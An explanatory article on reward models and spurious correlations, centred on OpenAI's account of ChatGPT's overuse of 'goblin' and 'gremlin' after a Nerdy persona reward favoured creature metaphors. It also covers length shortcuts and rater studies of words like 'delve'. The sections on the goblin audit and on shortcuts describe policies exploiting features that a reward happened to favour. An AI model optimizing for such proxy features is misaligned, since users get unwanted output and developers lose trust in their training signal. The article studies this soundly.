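# How reward models learn word habits from persona prompts, and how the habits spread through training

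## What is a reward model, and when is a correlation it learns spurious?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score estimating how good the answer is. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a language model to be, for example, polite, brief or playful. Because the reward model is fitted to examples, it can give a high score for the wrong reason. If a certain word often appears in playful answers, the word alone may raise the score, and training on that score will make the chatbot use the word far more than anyone asked for. In the best-documented case, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a score meant to encourage a nerdy manner (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

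### From raw text to chatbot

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage it is called a pretrained model, and it tends to continue a question rather than answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented chat model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Post-training is everything developers do to turn the first kind of behaviour into the second.

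Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other language models.

Next, the developers gather preference data by having someone mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The InstructGPT recipe repeats this about 100,000 times. The developers train a reward model on the marked pairs, then use it to train the language model with reinforcement learning (RL). The language model is now called the policy because it determines the output. It answers a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model scores these answers, which are called rollouts. The training algorithm then shifts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

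In SFT, a model learns to copy example text. In the preference stage, it learns from judgments of whole answers, including what to avoid. Lambert describes SFT as mostly teaching format and the preference stage as mostly shaping style, so a study of word habits has to start with the preference stage. Leading laboratories now run many rounds of both and add another kind of RL in which a fixed rule checks the answer, such as whether a sum is correct. "Reward signal" means any score used in training, whatever its source.

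### How comparisons become a score

Raters deliver verdicts of the form "A is better than B", and a reward model has to deliver numbers. The bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 0.5. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 0.73, and a two-point lead gives it 0.88.

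To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number once the model has read the whole answer. They then adjust the weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the pairs. This sum depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatise on the theory of deep learning, states that one can add any amount to all the scores under one prompt, and a different amount under the next, without changing any predicted preference. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own and is useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

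In the RL stage the policy π should earn high scores without wandering far from where it began. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score of the answers y that the policy writes. In the second, π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood when RL began, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the score is a proxy for quality, and a policy trained to maximize the score without it tends to find answers that score well and read badly.

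This objective has an exact solution, and it is worth looking at:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its score and nothing else. Two answers with equal scores get an equal boost, whether the points came from wit or from the mention of a badger. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in total. It has no bearing on whether the movement goes in a sensible direction.

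Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution so that it needs no separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The policy then learns directly from the preference pairs, and can pick up an accidental regularity in them just as a reward model can.

### Personas, and the question of who gives the score

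A developer can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message to a chatbot. These may include a persona, meaning a character or manner for the model to adopt. Lambert gives the example of a system prompt that describes the model as a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate. The goblin case involved one of several personas that ChatGPT users could select, and its instructions specified an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

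Writing a good system prompt is cheap, but the model may follow it feebly, so developers also train for it. The training can be confined to one persona quite simply. In the formulas above, x stands for everything the model reads before it answers, system prompt included. The developer draws a user's question, puts the persona's instructions in front of it for some rollouts and leaves them out for others, and computes the persona score only for the rollouts that had the instructions. One can write the total reward as

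general score + (persona score if the persona is on, otherwise nothing).

OpenAI states that it applied its Nerdy rewards only to answers in the Nerdy condition. However, the same model, with the same weights, generates answers both with and without the Nerdy persona.

The persona score can come from human raters or from a language model that applies written criteria. Human raters compare answers, perhaps instructed to choose the nerdier one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as Lambert describes it, a language model is given two answers and a principle from a list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its picks replace human choices as preference data. A more recent practice uses rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt. One of Lambert's examples, for a request to plan a museum exhibit, requires exactly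 five artefacts, which is easy to verify. It also requires the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which is a matter of style and leaves the judging model a good deal of room for interpretation.

The automated method is established for training personality. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, has said that the model generates questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait, without any human data. The method is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent.

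Knowing whether human raters or a model produced the scores helps trace where a word habit started. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Human raters disagree, so their idiosyncrasies partly cancel out, whereas a single judging model applies the same leaning thousands of times. If raters produced the scores, the habit may come from their taste or their instructions. If a model produced them, it may come from the scoring criteria or the model's own habits. Published accounts often leave the source unclear. For example, OpenAI describes a "reward signal" originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, which could have come from either.

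### When a correlation is spurious

Suppose a developer wants a playful persona, so raters see pairs of answers and choose the more playful one. Playful writers like animal metaphors, and the more playful answer in each pair happens to contain one (a memory leak is "a raccoon that never throws anything out"), while the duller answer contains none. The raters choose these answers for their playfulness, without thinking about the animals.

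Now fit a very simple reward model to these choices, one that gives *a* points for playfulness and *b* points for an animal metaphor. Every winner scores a + b and every loser scores zero. Any split with a + b = 2 therefore gives every winner the same probability, 0.88, and the training loss is identical down to the last digit. The splits part company only on answers of a kind that the data did not contain:

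| Points for playfulness, for an animal | Typical winner in the data | Playful answer built on a pun, no animal | Dry answer with an animal in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first row is the reward model that the developer wanted, and the last is an animal detector. The preference data doesn't show which of them training has produced, because each record holds only a prompt, two answers and a mark for the preferred one, not the reason for the preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity, meaning that the Bradley–Terry loss models which answer won but not which dimension decided it.

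A correlation between a feature and high scores is spurious if it exists for some reason other than the feature making the answer better. Papers use different terms for this distinction. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) distinguish core features, on which the preference depends, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data and may stop doing so once the model is in use. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the terms "genuine drivers of quality" and "spurious correlates".

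In real data, unlike in the example, some playful answers will have no animals in them, but this helps only partly. Moya and colleagues describe two ways a model can come to rely on a spurious feature, in a simplified setting where the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, up to a normalising term. In the first, the feature predicts the winner directly because winners contain more animals than losers across the whole data set. In the second, which they call leakage, the difference in animals between two answers correlates with the difference in playfulness and so inherits some of its predictive power. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting another million pairs in the same way would not remove the reliance.

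Length is the familiar example. The answers raters prefer are often longer, and reward models come to reward length whether or not the extra words serve the prompt. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes length as the best-studied of these "shortcuts".

Shortcuts are hard to notice during training. Developers normally test a reward model on pairs held back from the same collection. In those pairs, animals still appear alongside playfulness, so a model that only detects animals gets a perfect score. In Ye and colleagues' formal description, the accuracy of such a model collapses only on data where the spurious feature no longer goes with the preferred answer.

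Training on spurious features does not always do harm. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted such features on purpose. In one set-up, the correct answers to questions about a document contain an irrelevant date, such as 1947, and the incorrect answers contain none. They planted the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training pairs and trained Llama models of three sizes by SFT, by DPO and by a method related to DPO. Accuracy often fell as the share rose, but in some settings it held steady or improved. On document questions with a planted word or date, accuracy was roughly 0.40 to 0.48 with SFT and 0.30 to 0.34 with the two preference methods, but on arithmetic the preference methods were more accurate. These scores measure correctness, and a model can answer correctly while still including a needless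 1947, so they are weak evidence of how often a planted word would appear as a habit.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a sound reward as a score that would stay the same if only the spurious feature changed. Replacing the raccoon with an equally playful image of an overstuffed cupboard, for example, should not change the score. The paper also points out that if the same irrelevant factor sways every rater, that factor cannot be distinguished from a real cause of quality using the data alone. Somebody therefore has to decide what the score is supposed to measure on grounds other than the data.

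### One word, two prompts

That decision depends on the prompt. A user who has chosen a playful persona and asks why a program leaks memory may like the raccoon, but a parent who has chosen no persona and asks how much paracetamol a four-year-old can take will not. *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's RLHF Book course slides, points out that preferences depend on context and framing. The score is therefore a function of both the prompt and the answer.

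Rewarding the animal could be a mistake in two ways, which call for different remedies. The raters may never have cared about animals, in which case the correlation was spurious even under the playful persona. Or they may have enjoyed the raccoon, in which case the reward was correct under that persona and the mistake would be to apply it to the parent's question. The comparisons don't show whether the reward should carry over. Each one compares two answers to the same prompt, so pairs collected under the playful persona determine score differences under that persona but not under a plain prompt.

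A lexical tic, a word that a model uses far more often than its subject calls for, adds another difficulty because the overuse becomes visible only across thousands of answers. A rater who compares two answers sees at most one or two goblins and may reasonably reward them, since OpenAI grants that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming.

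## Why did ChatGPT begin to mention goblins?

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI said that it had trained its models with a score for nerdiness, that the score tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and that the habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy persona. The evidence that the score favoured those answers is fairly good, but the evidence that the habit then spread is weaker. OpenAI offers almost no evidence about where the word came from.

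### The first count

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen ChatGPT mention goblins and gremlins a few times and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more.

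A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as often, but a word that appears once in a million answers can increase that much without anybody noticing. OpenAI published no absolute rate from before or after the launch. It recalls that the prevalence "did not look especially alarming" at the time, and outsiders can't show from public information that this judgment was wrong.

By March 2026, with GPT-5.4, goblins appeared often enough for users to notice without counting. On the forum Hacker News, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* by pants2 listed three mentions from four messages of one chat, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Barron Roth, a product manager, told the Wall Street Journal that the chatbot had called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin". He counted more than 20 unprompted mentions, according to the extract in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins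 That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. Mother Jones (2026) collected more examples, including "ovens are filthy little goblins".

In all of these examples, the goblin is a metaphor for something small that causes trouble, such as a bug or an oven. Hardly anyone was complaining about conversations on folklore. pants2 estimated that the habit appeared in over half of all conversations, but people who post about an annoyance are not a random sample, and pants2 does not mention which persona was switched on.

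### Two thirds of the goblins from one persona

The rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation, and this time OpenAI sorted ChatGPT's traffic by persona. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The two shares together give the relative frequency:

(mentions per response under Nerdy) / (mentions per response elsewhere) = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

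So a Nerdy response mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as a response under the other settings. The shares do not determine the actual rates. If ChatGPT overall mentioned one goblin per thousand responses, then Nerdy mentioned one in about 37 and the other settings one in about 2,900. Both rates would rise or fall in proportion to the overall rate. The other settings have a rough ceiling of one goblin per 78 responses, which is the rate they would have averaged if every Nerdy response had contained one.

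Some of the gap must come from the users. People who pick a nerdy persona presumably ask more about debugging and fantasy games than other people do, so a few of the goblins would have appeared even without the persona's instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that those instructions also explain some of the gap. They ask for a nerdy mentor and tell the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", to enjoy the strangeness of the world and to avoid "the trap of self-seriousness". The extracts that OpenAI published don't mention any creatures, but calling a bug a goblin is an easy way for a model to be playful.

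OpenAI takes the concentration as evidence that the models had not merely picked up a fashion from the internet, which it argues would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This argument is not strong on its own. If a model had learned from the internet that jokey people say "goblin", a prompt that asks for jokes would bring out the word, and the mentions would cluster under that prompt even if no reward had encouraged them. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to look at how the mentions changed over time and at the rewards themselves.

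OpenAI published a chart showing how much the use of "goblin" grew under each persona between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces the chart and gives the interval as December to March.

| Persona | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
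| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | slightly down | just under 1 |

The nearly 40-fold rise in the top row applies only to the Nerdy persona, but Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, reports it as a rise across ChatGPT. The overall rise must be far smaller. It would be about 4.5-fold if mentions outside Nerdy grew at the Default persona's rate, and just under 18-fold if they grew as fast as Quirky's. Both estimates assume that the 2.5% and 66.7% figures describe the period of GPT-5.4 and that each persona kept its share of the traffic.

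The same assumptions give an estimate of the ratio between Nerdy's rate and the rate for everything else in GPT-5.2. Nerdy's rate grew 39.8-fold. If the rate for everything else grew 1.64-fold, as Default's did, a final ratio of 78 implies a starting ratio of about 3 (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). If it grew as fast as Quirky's, the starting ratio would be about 16. In both cases, most of Nerdy's lead was new. The instructions alone don't explain this well, unless OpenAI rewrote them between the two models, which it does not report. Something between the two models had changed how the model responded to the persona, and OpenAI suspected the training that teaches it to follow persona instructions.

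### Comparing answers to the same task

During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several answers to the same task, and one or more reward signals score each answer. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, and to check which reward signals had given higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

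In an example with invented numbers, the policy writes eight answers to a task that asks it to explain a memory leak. The three answers that mention a gremlin average 6.1 points from a reward signal, and the other five average 5.8, so the uplift for that task is 0.3. Repeating this over every task in a dataset gives an uplift for the dataset. OpenAI does not publish its exact formula, but it reports that the Nerdy reward stood out at once, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

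Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) correctly reports the 76.2% figure as a share of datasets. Some retellings call it a share of cases, which wrongly suggests that goblin answers won about three comparisons in four. A dataset counts as positive whether the creature answers scored slightly or much higher on average, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the increase, which OpenAI did not publish.

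It also did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16 of them. If each dataset had an even chance of favoring the creature answers, 16 or more out of 21 would do so about once in 75 tries. With 42 or 63 datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance. This calculation assumes that the datasets are independent, which they may not be, but the reward probably did tend to favor creatures. In nearly a quarter of the datasets, though, the creature answers gained nothing or scored lower.

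The audit compares answers to the same request, so differences in who chooses the Nerdy persona can't explain its result. But an answer that calls a memory leak a gremlin is probably jokier throughout than one that doesn't, and a reward for nerdy playfulness should score it higher for that reason. OpenAI concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". The audit supports the claim that answers with these metaphors scored higher, but it can't show whether the creatures or the surrounding wit raised the scores. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and rescoring the answer would help separate the two, but OpenAI reports no such test.

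The policy mentions goblins more often whether the reward favored the word itself or playfulness in general, but the right repair depends on which it favored. The reward was faulty if it favored the word. If it favored playfulness, it did roughly what its designers intended, and the policy happened to produce a narrow range of playful writing.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so the audit leaves a third of the goblin mentions unexplained. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often the two words appeared during training in samples with and without it. As mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit emerged by transfer, meaning that a habit trained under one prompt appeared under others.

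Equal relative increases can be very different in percentage points. Suppose goblins appear in 2% of Nerdy samples and 0.03% of plain ones, and both rates then quadruple, to 8% and 0.12%. Nerdy samples have gained six percentage points and plain samples less than a tenth of one. The habit has spread, but it has also become narrower in the sense that the percentage-point gap between the training prompt and other prompts has widened.

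This result is hard to reconcile with the chart of growth by persona. If the two rates always grew by the same factor, their ratio would stay constant. But in ChatGPT, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" grew 40-fold under Nerdy and 1.6-fold under Default. Differences in the data may explain the mismatch. The training curves may cover a single stage of training, while the chart compares two finished products that differ in many other respects. The samples without the Nerdy prompt may have included Quirky and Cynical prompts, where growth was much faster than under Default. The training figures also combine goblins with gremlins, while the chart counts only goblins. OpenAI doesn't say which run the curves come from or what the other prompts were. Until it does, the chart is better evidence of what users saw, and it shows a real but modest spread into ordinary answers.

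The two rates may also have risen together because of a common cause. For example, a general reward that slightly favored whimsical writing could have raised both. OpenAI could test this by training the same model again without the Nerdy reward and checking whether goblins still become common in plain samples. That would be expensive at OpenAI's scale, and it reports no such run. It says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. It also proposes that the habit spreads when developers reuse rollouts containing the tic as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to use the word.

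### Did human raters like goblins?

People were blaming the raters before OpenAI had explained anything. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written as the story broke, collects guesses from social media. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a couple of raters "must have been really into it" and that some quirk of training had overweighted their enthusiasm. Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote that she rather hoped the human labellers simply loved goblins.

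Some press coverage then added human raters to OpenAI's account. Mother Jones described reinforcement learning as a process in which human evaluators rank responses, and reported that the playful responses had done better. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News the likely source was a stage of fine-tuning in which people give the model feedback on its answers.

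That may be right, but OpenAI has not said so. Its account mentions no raters, and a judging model could equally have produced the Nerdy scores. Such a model might have tended to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins, and this tendency could have been strong if the model came from the same family as the policy. OpenAI presumably knows whether raters or a model produced the scores.

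### The repairs, and why GPT-5.5 had goblins anyway

OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in mid-March 2026, shortly after launching GPT-5.4. A graph of weekly averages shows mentions of goblins and gremlins dropping in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement. If Nerdy accounted for two thirds of goblin mentions, and its users moved to settings where such mentions were 78 times rarer, total mentions would fall by about 66% without any change to the model's weights. The drop therefore confirms that most of the mentions came from Nerdy, but it does not show whether the model had lost the habit.

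To fix the training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When OpenAI searched that model's supervised fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

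GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy persona, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy's retirement had reduced its use of those words. This is the best evidence in the account that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, since no GPT-5.5 user could have triggered it by selecting Nerdy. It doesn't show how GPT-5.5 acquired the habit. The contaminated examples may have been enough, or GPT-5.5 may have been trained with the Nerdy reward still in place, which OpenAI doesn't confirm or deny.

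OpenAI's employees noticed that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. When the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, he got something closer to a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The model was already trained, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins, gremlins, trolls, ogres, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. The instructions also require the tone of the final answer to match the model's personality, according to an extract in Gizmodo's *‘Never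 Talk About Goblins’*.

This ban made the goblins news. OpenAI had put the instructions online with the rest of the Codex code, and users found the line. Within days, OpenAI published its explanation. It also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for anyone who prefers the model as it was.

A little evidence also came from outside OpenAI. Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of competing models, posted a plot of creature words across successive GPT models that confirmed the trend. Arena said it used no instruction against mentioning gremlins, so its visitors were getting GPT-5.5 as trained.

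*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to reproduce the habit by asking five models short questions, ten times each. When asked without a system prompt for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. When asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned a goblin once, and the later models never did. The paper treats these results as evidence against a side effect of training on human feedback, and leans towards explaining the habit as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

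The results are real, but they concern literal goblins, which a question about creatures or favourite words invites. The habit was to use goblins as metaphors while explaining something unrelated. The samples were also tiny. If one answer in 78 mentions a goblin, a sample of ten answers will contain none 88% of the time. A commenter under the post got frequent goblins by accident. Their standing instructions to GPT-5.5 asked for a wry sense of humour, and after they told the model that they liked the goblins, the creatures appeared in every other reply. A user can evidently recreate something like the Nerdy persona in a line or two, and retiring the official one doesn't prevent that.

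Filtering the data and removing the reward should have affected the models that OpenAI trained afterwards, but there seem to be no public figures for those models. OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has headings for jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception and unintended messages between agents, but its chapters on safety and alignment have none for verbal habits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, jokingly promised GPT-6 "with extra goblins", as TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* reports. In another post he joked about naming the next model "goblin", according to ProPakistani's *ChatGPT’s Next Model Could Be Called ‘Goblin’* (2026).

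### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, but says it "may have started earlier" and links to a thread on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Users in that thread commented on the habit in April 2025, seven months before GPT-5.1.

*The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (Ace Linguist, 2026) traces the words further back, through the chat history of its author, a language blogger. ChatGPT first used "gremlin" with the blogger on 23 November 2024, when the model was GPT-4o. The word came back on 23 March 2025 and was frequent through March and April. "Goblin" first appeared on 27 March 2025, in a conversation that no longer loads, so the blogger can only guess that the model was again GPT-4o. GPT-5 used "gremlin" in August. One person's history, with no count of the conversations without creatures, can't establish how often ChatGPT used these words, but it does show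 that ChatGPT was using them a year before OpenAI measured them.

The Nerdy reward could be the origin of the habit only if OpenAI was already training with it by November 2024. OpenAI doesn't say when that training took place, but nothing in its account suggests it began that early. More likely, the models already mentioned goblins and gremlins occasionally, and the reward made those mentions much more frequent.

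Reinforcement learning more or less requires some early mentions of goblins, because the policy learns from answers it has written itself, and a reward can't raise the frequency of a word that never appears in them. The early mentions therefore don't contradict OpenAI's explanation of the later growth. They do weaken its case against an internet fashion, because a fashion could well have led to the first mentions, which the reward then made more frequent.

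The blog Ace Linguist suggests that the habit may have come from Tumblr, whose users have long called themselves gremlins and goblins, and that usage has since spread to Reddit. OpenAI struck a deal for Reddit's content in 2024 and reportedly one for Tumblr's as well. The creatures became frequent in the blogger's chats a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It is not publicly known whether the new data arrived in time for that model, and the blogger admits to guessing. The creatures appeared in the blogger's casual conversations but never in Codex, which the blogger addresses only in an authoritative voice. If that holds for other users, the models associated goblins with informality before any reward for nerdiness was on record, and a persona that asked for playful language would have made goblins more common in the rollouts from the start.

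## Do human raters favour particular words, and can a style instruction change which?

Outsiders can't check whether human raters rewarded mentions of goblins, but two experiments have tested raters on an older habit, chatbots' frequent use of "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" in scientific prose. The results suggest that raters have a slight preference for some of these words and against the ones that have become notorious. Neither experiment tests whether asking raters for a playful or nerdy answer changes which words they favour.

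### The backlash against "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They kept the 21 words whose rise had no obvious cause (which ruled out "omicron") and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The most extreme, "delves", rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. In abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for the study, it occurred 183 times per million.

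To see whether raters might be responsible, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. They asked 201 recruits from India which abstract they preferred. After exclusions, 607 ratings of 30 pairs remained. The raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.174).

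In half of the pairs, the word-rich abstract had "delve" in its first sentence. An exploratory analysis found that raters disfavoured these abstracts (p = 0.023), while in the other pairs they very slightly preferred the word-rich abstract. Juzek and Ward suspect that many recruits already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. This is plausible, because the investor Paul Graham had called the word a sign of ChatGPT's writing in an April 2024 post that drew over 17 million views, as Ugwuanyi (2026) recounts in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*.

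The design also put the favoured words at a disadvantage. Requiring an abstract to include "surpasses" makes it worse if the paper doesn't claim to outperform anything. And with about 300 ratings for each kind of pair, the experiment was too small to detect a preference of two or three percentage points.

A backlash among raters against overused words could in principle change which words the next model favours. When Juzek and Ward repeated the writing task with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They mention raters' reactions as one possible cause, along with deliberate intervention by OpenAI and quirks of their own method.

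### Counting words before and after preference training

Juzek and Ward's next attempt, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B. The Base version has only been through pretraining, while the Instruct version has also been through later stages, including DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs. Both continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chatbots could have influenced the authors.

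"Nuanced" showed the largest increase, from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, a rise of about 8,300%. Each version wrote a little over two million words, so Base used the word only once or twice and Instruct used it roughly a hundred times. Instruct plainly uses it more, but one extra occurrence in Base could have cut the percentage by almost half. "Radar" also increased, because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not.

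The list as a whole is more convincing than its top entry. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base, and 813 of them were also more frequent in Instruct than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by chatbots. The list included 28 of them, so most of these words become more common somewhere between Base and Instruct.

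### The rating experiment

To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of texts that differed mainly in vocabulary. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept those of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words from the 2024 study, such as "delve", which left 8,710 abstracts.

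They scored each text by adding up, over all its words, the percentage by which Instruct used the word more than Base, then dividing by 1,000. Within each set they paired the highest-scoring text with the lowest and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps, matched for length. The word-rich texts averaged 7.2 points and the word-poor ones 1.7. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average word-rich text's total score, so one adjective could make a text count as word-rich.

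Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person saw 20 of the pairs in random order, with the sides shuffled, along with a few attention checks. Juzek and Ward then dropped 158 people for failing the checks, 18 for answering implausibly fast and 11 for completing too little. That left 213 people and 4,039 ratings out of a possible 8,000.

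The raters chose the word-rich version over the word-poor one 52.4% of the time. The table compares this result with those of the 2024 experiment, whose percentages come from its regression coefficients.

| Pairs | Choices for the word-rich version |
|---|---|
| 2024, "delve" in the first sentence | about 42% |
| 2024, other favoured words | about 52% |
| 2025, all pairs | 52.4% |
| 2025, pairs with "nuanced" | 46.6% |
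| 2025, pairs without "nuanced" | 54.5% |

### Does the preference hold across raters and texts?

Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, based on a chi-square test with p < 0.01. That test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, but 213 people made about 19 choices each, all from the same 30 pairs. If a few of the word-rich abstracts happened to be better written, every rater who saw them would be more likely to choose them, which would inflate the measured preference for the words.

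A mixed-effects model deals with this by letting raters and pairs each have their own leanings. Juzek and Ward fitted one and report an average of 0.524 with z = 33.2, which they take as confirmation. However, this z measures the distance from zero, so it shows only that people chose the word-rich version more often than never. The relevant comparison is with 0.5. The reported z implies a standard error of 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016, and so

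(0.524 − 0.5) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5.

If raters chose at random, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight (p ≈ 0.13). The experiment is therefore suggestive but doesn't establish that the preference would hold for a new set of abstracts.

The model's reported variance between pairs is 0.006, which is a standard deviation of about eight percentage points around the average of 52.4%. If the pairs follow a bell curve, raters would lean towards the word-poor version in nearly four pairs out of ten. The reported variance between raters is larger, at 0.104.

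Some of the variation between pairs seems to come from "nuanced". The averages in the table imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained it, and in those the raters preferred the version without it. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the fact and ask for more data before anyone relies on it. They suggest that the word stood out to raters, as "delve" had. But this is a problem for their larger argument, because "nuanced" is the word whose frequency rose most between Base and Instruct. If raters dislike it, their preferences don't explain the rise well, unless the people who rated answers for Meta had not yet learned to associate the word with chatbots.

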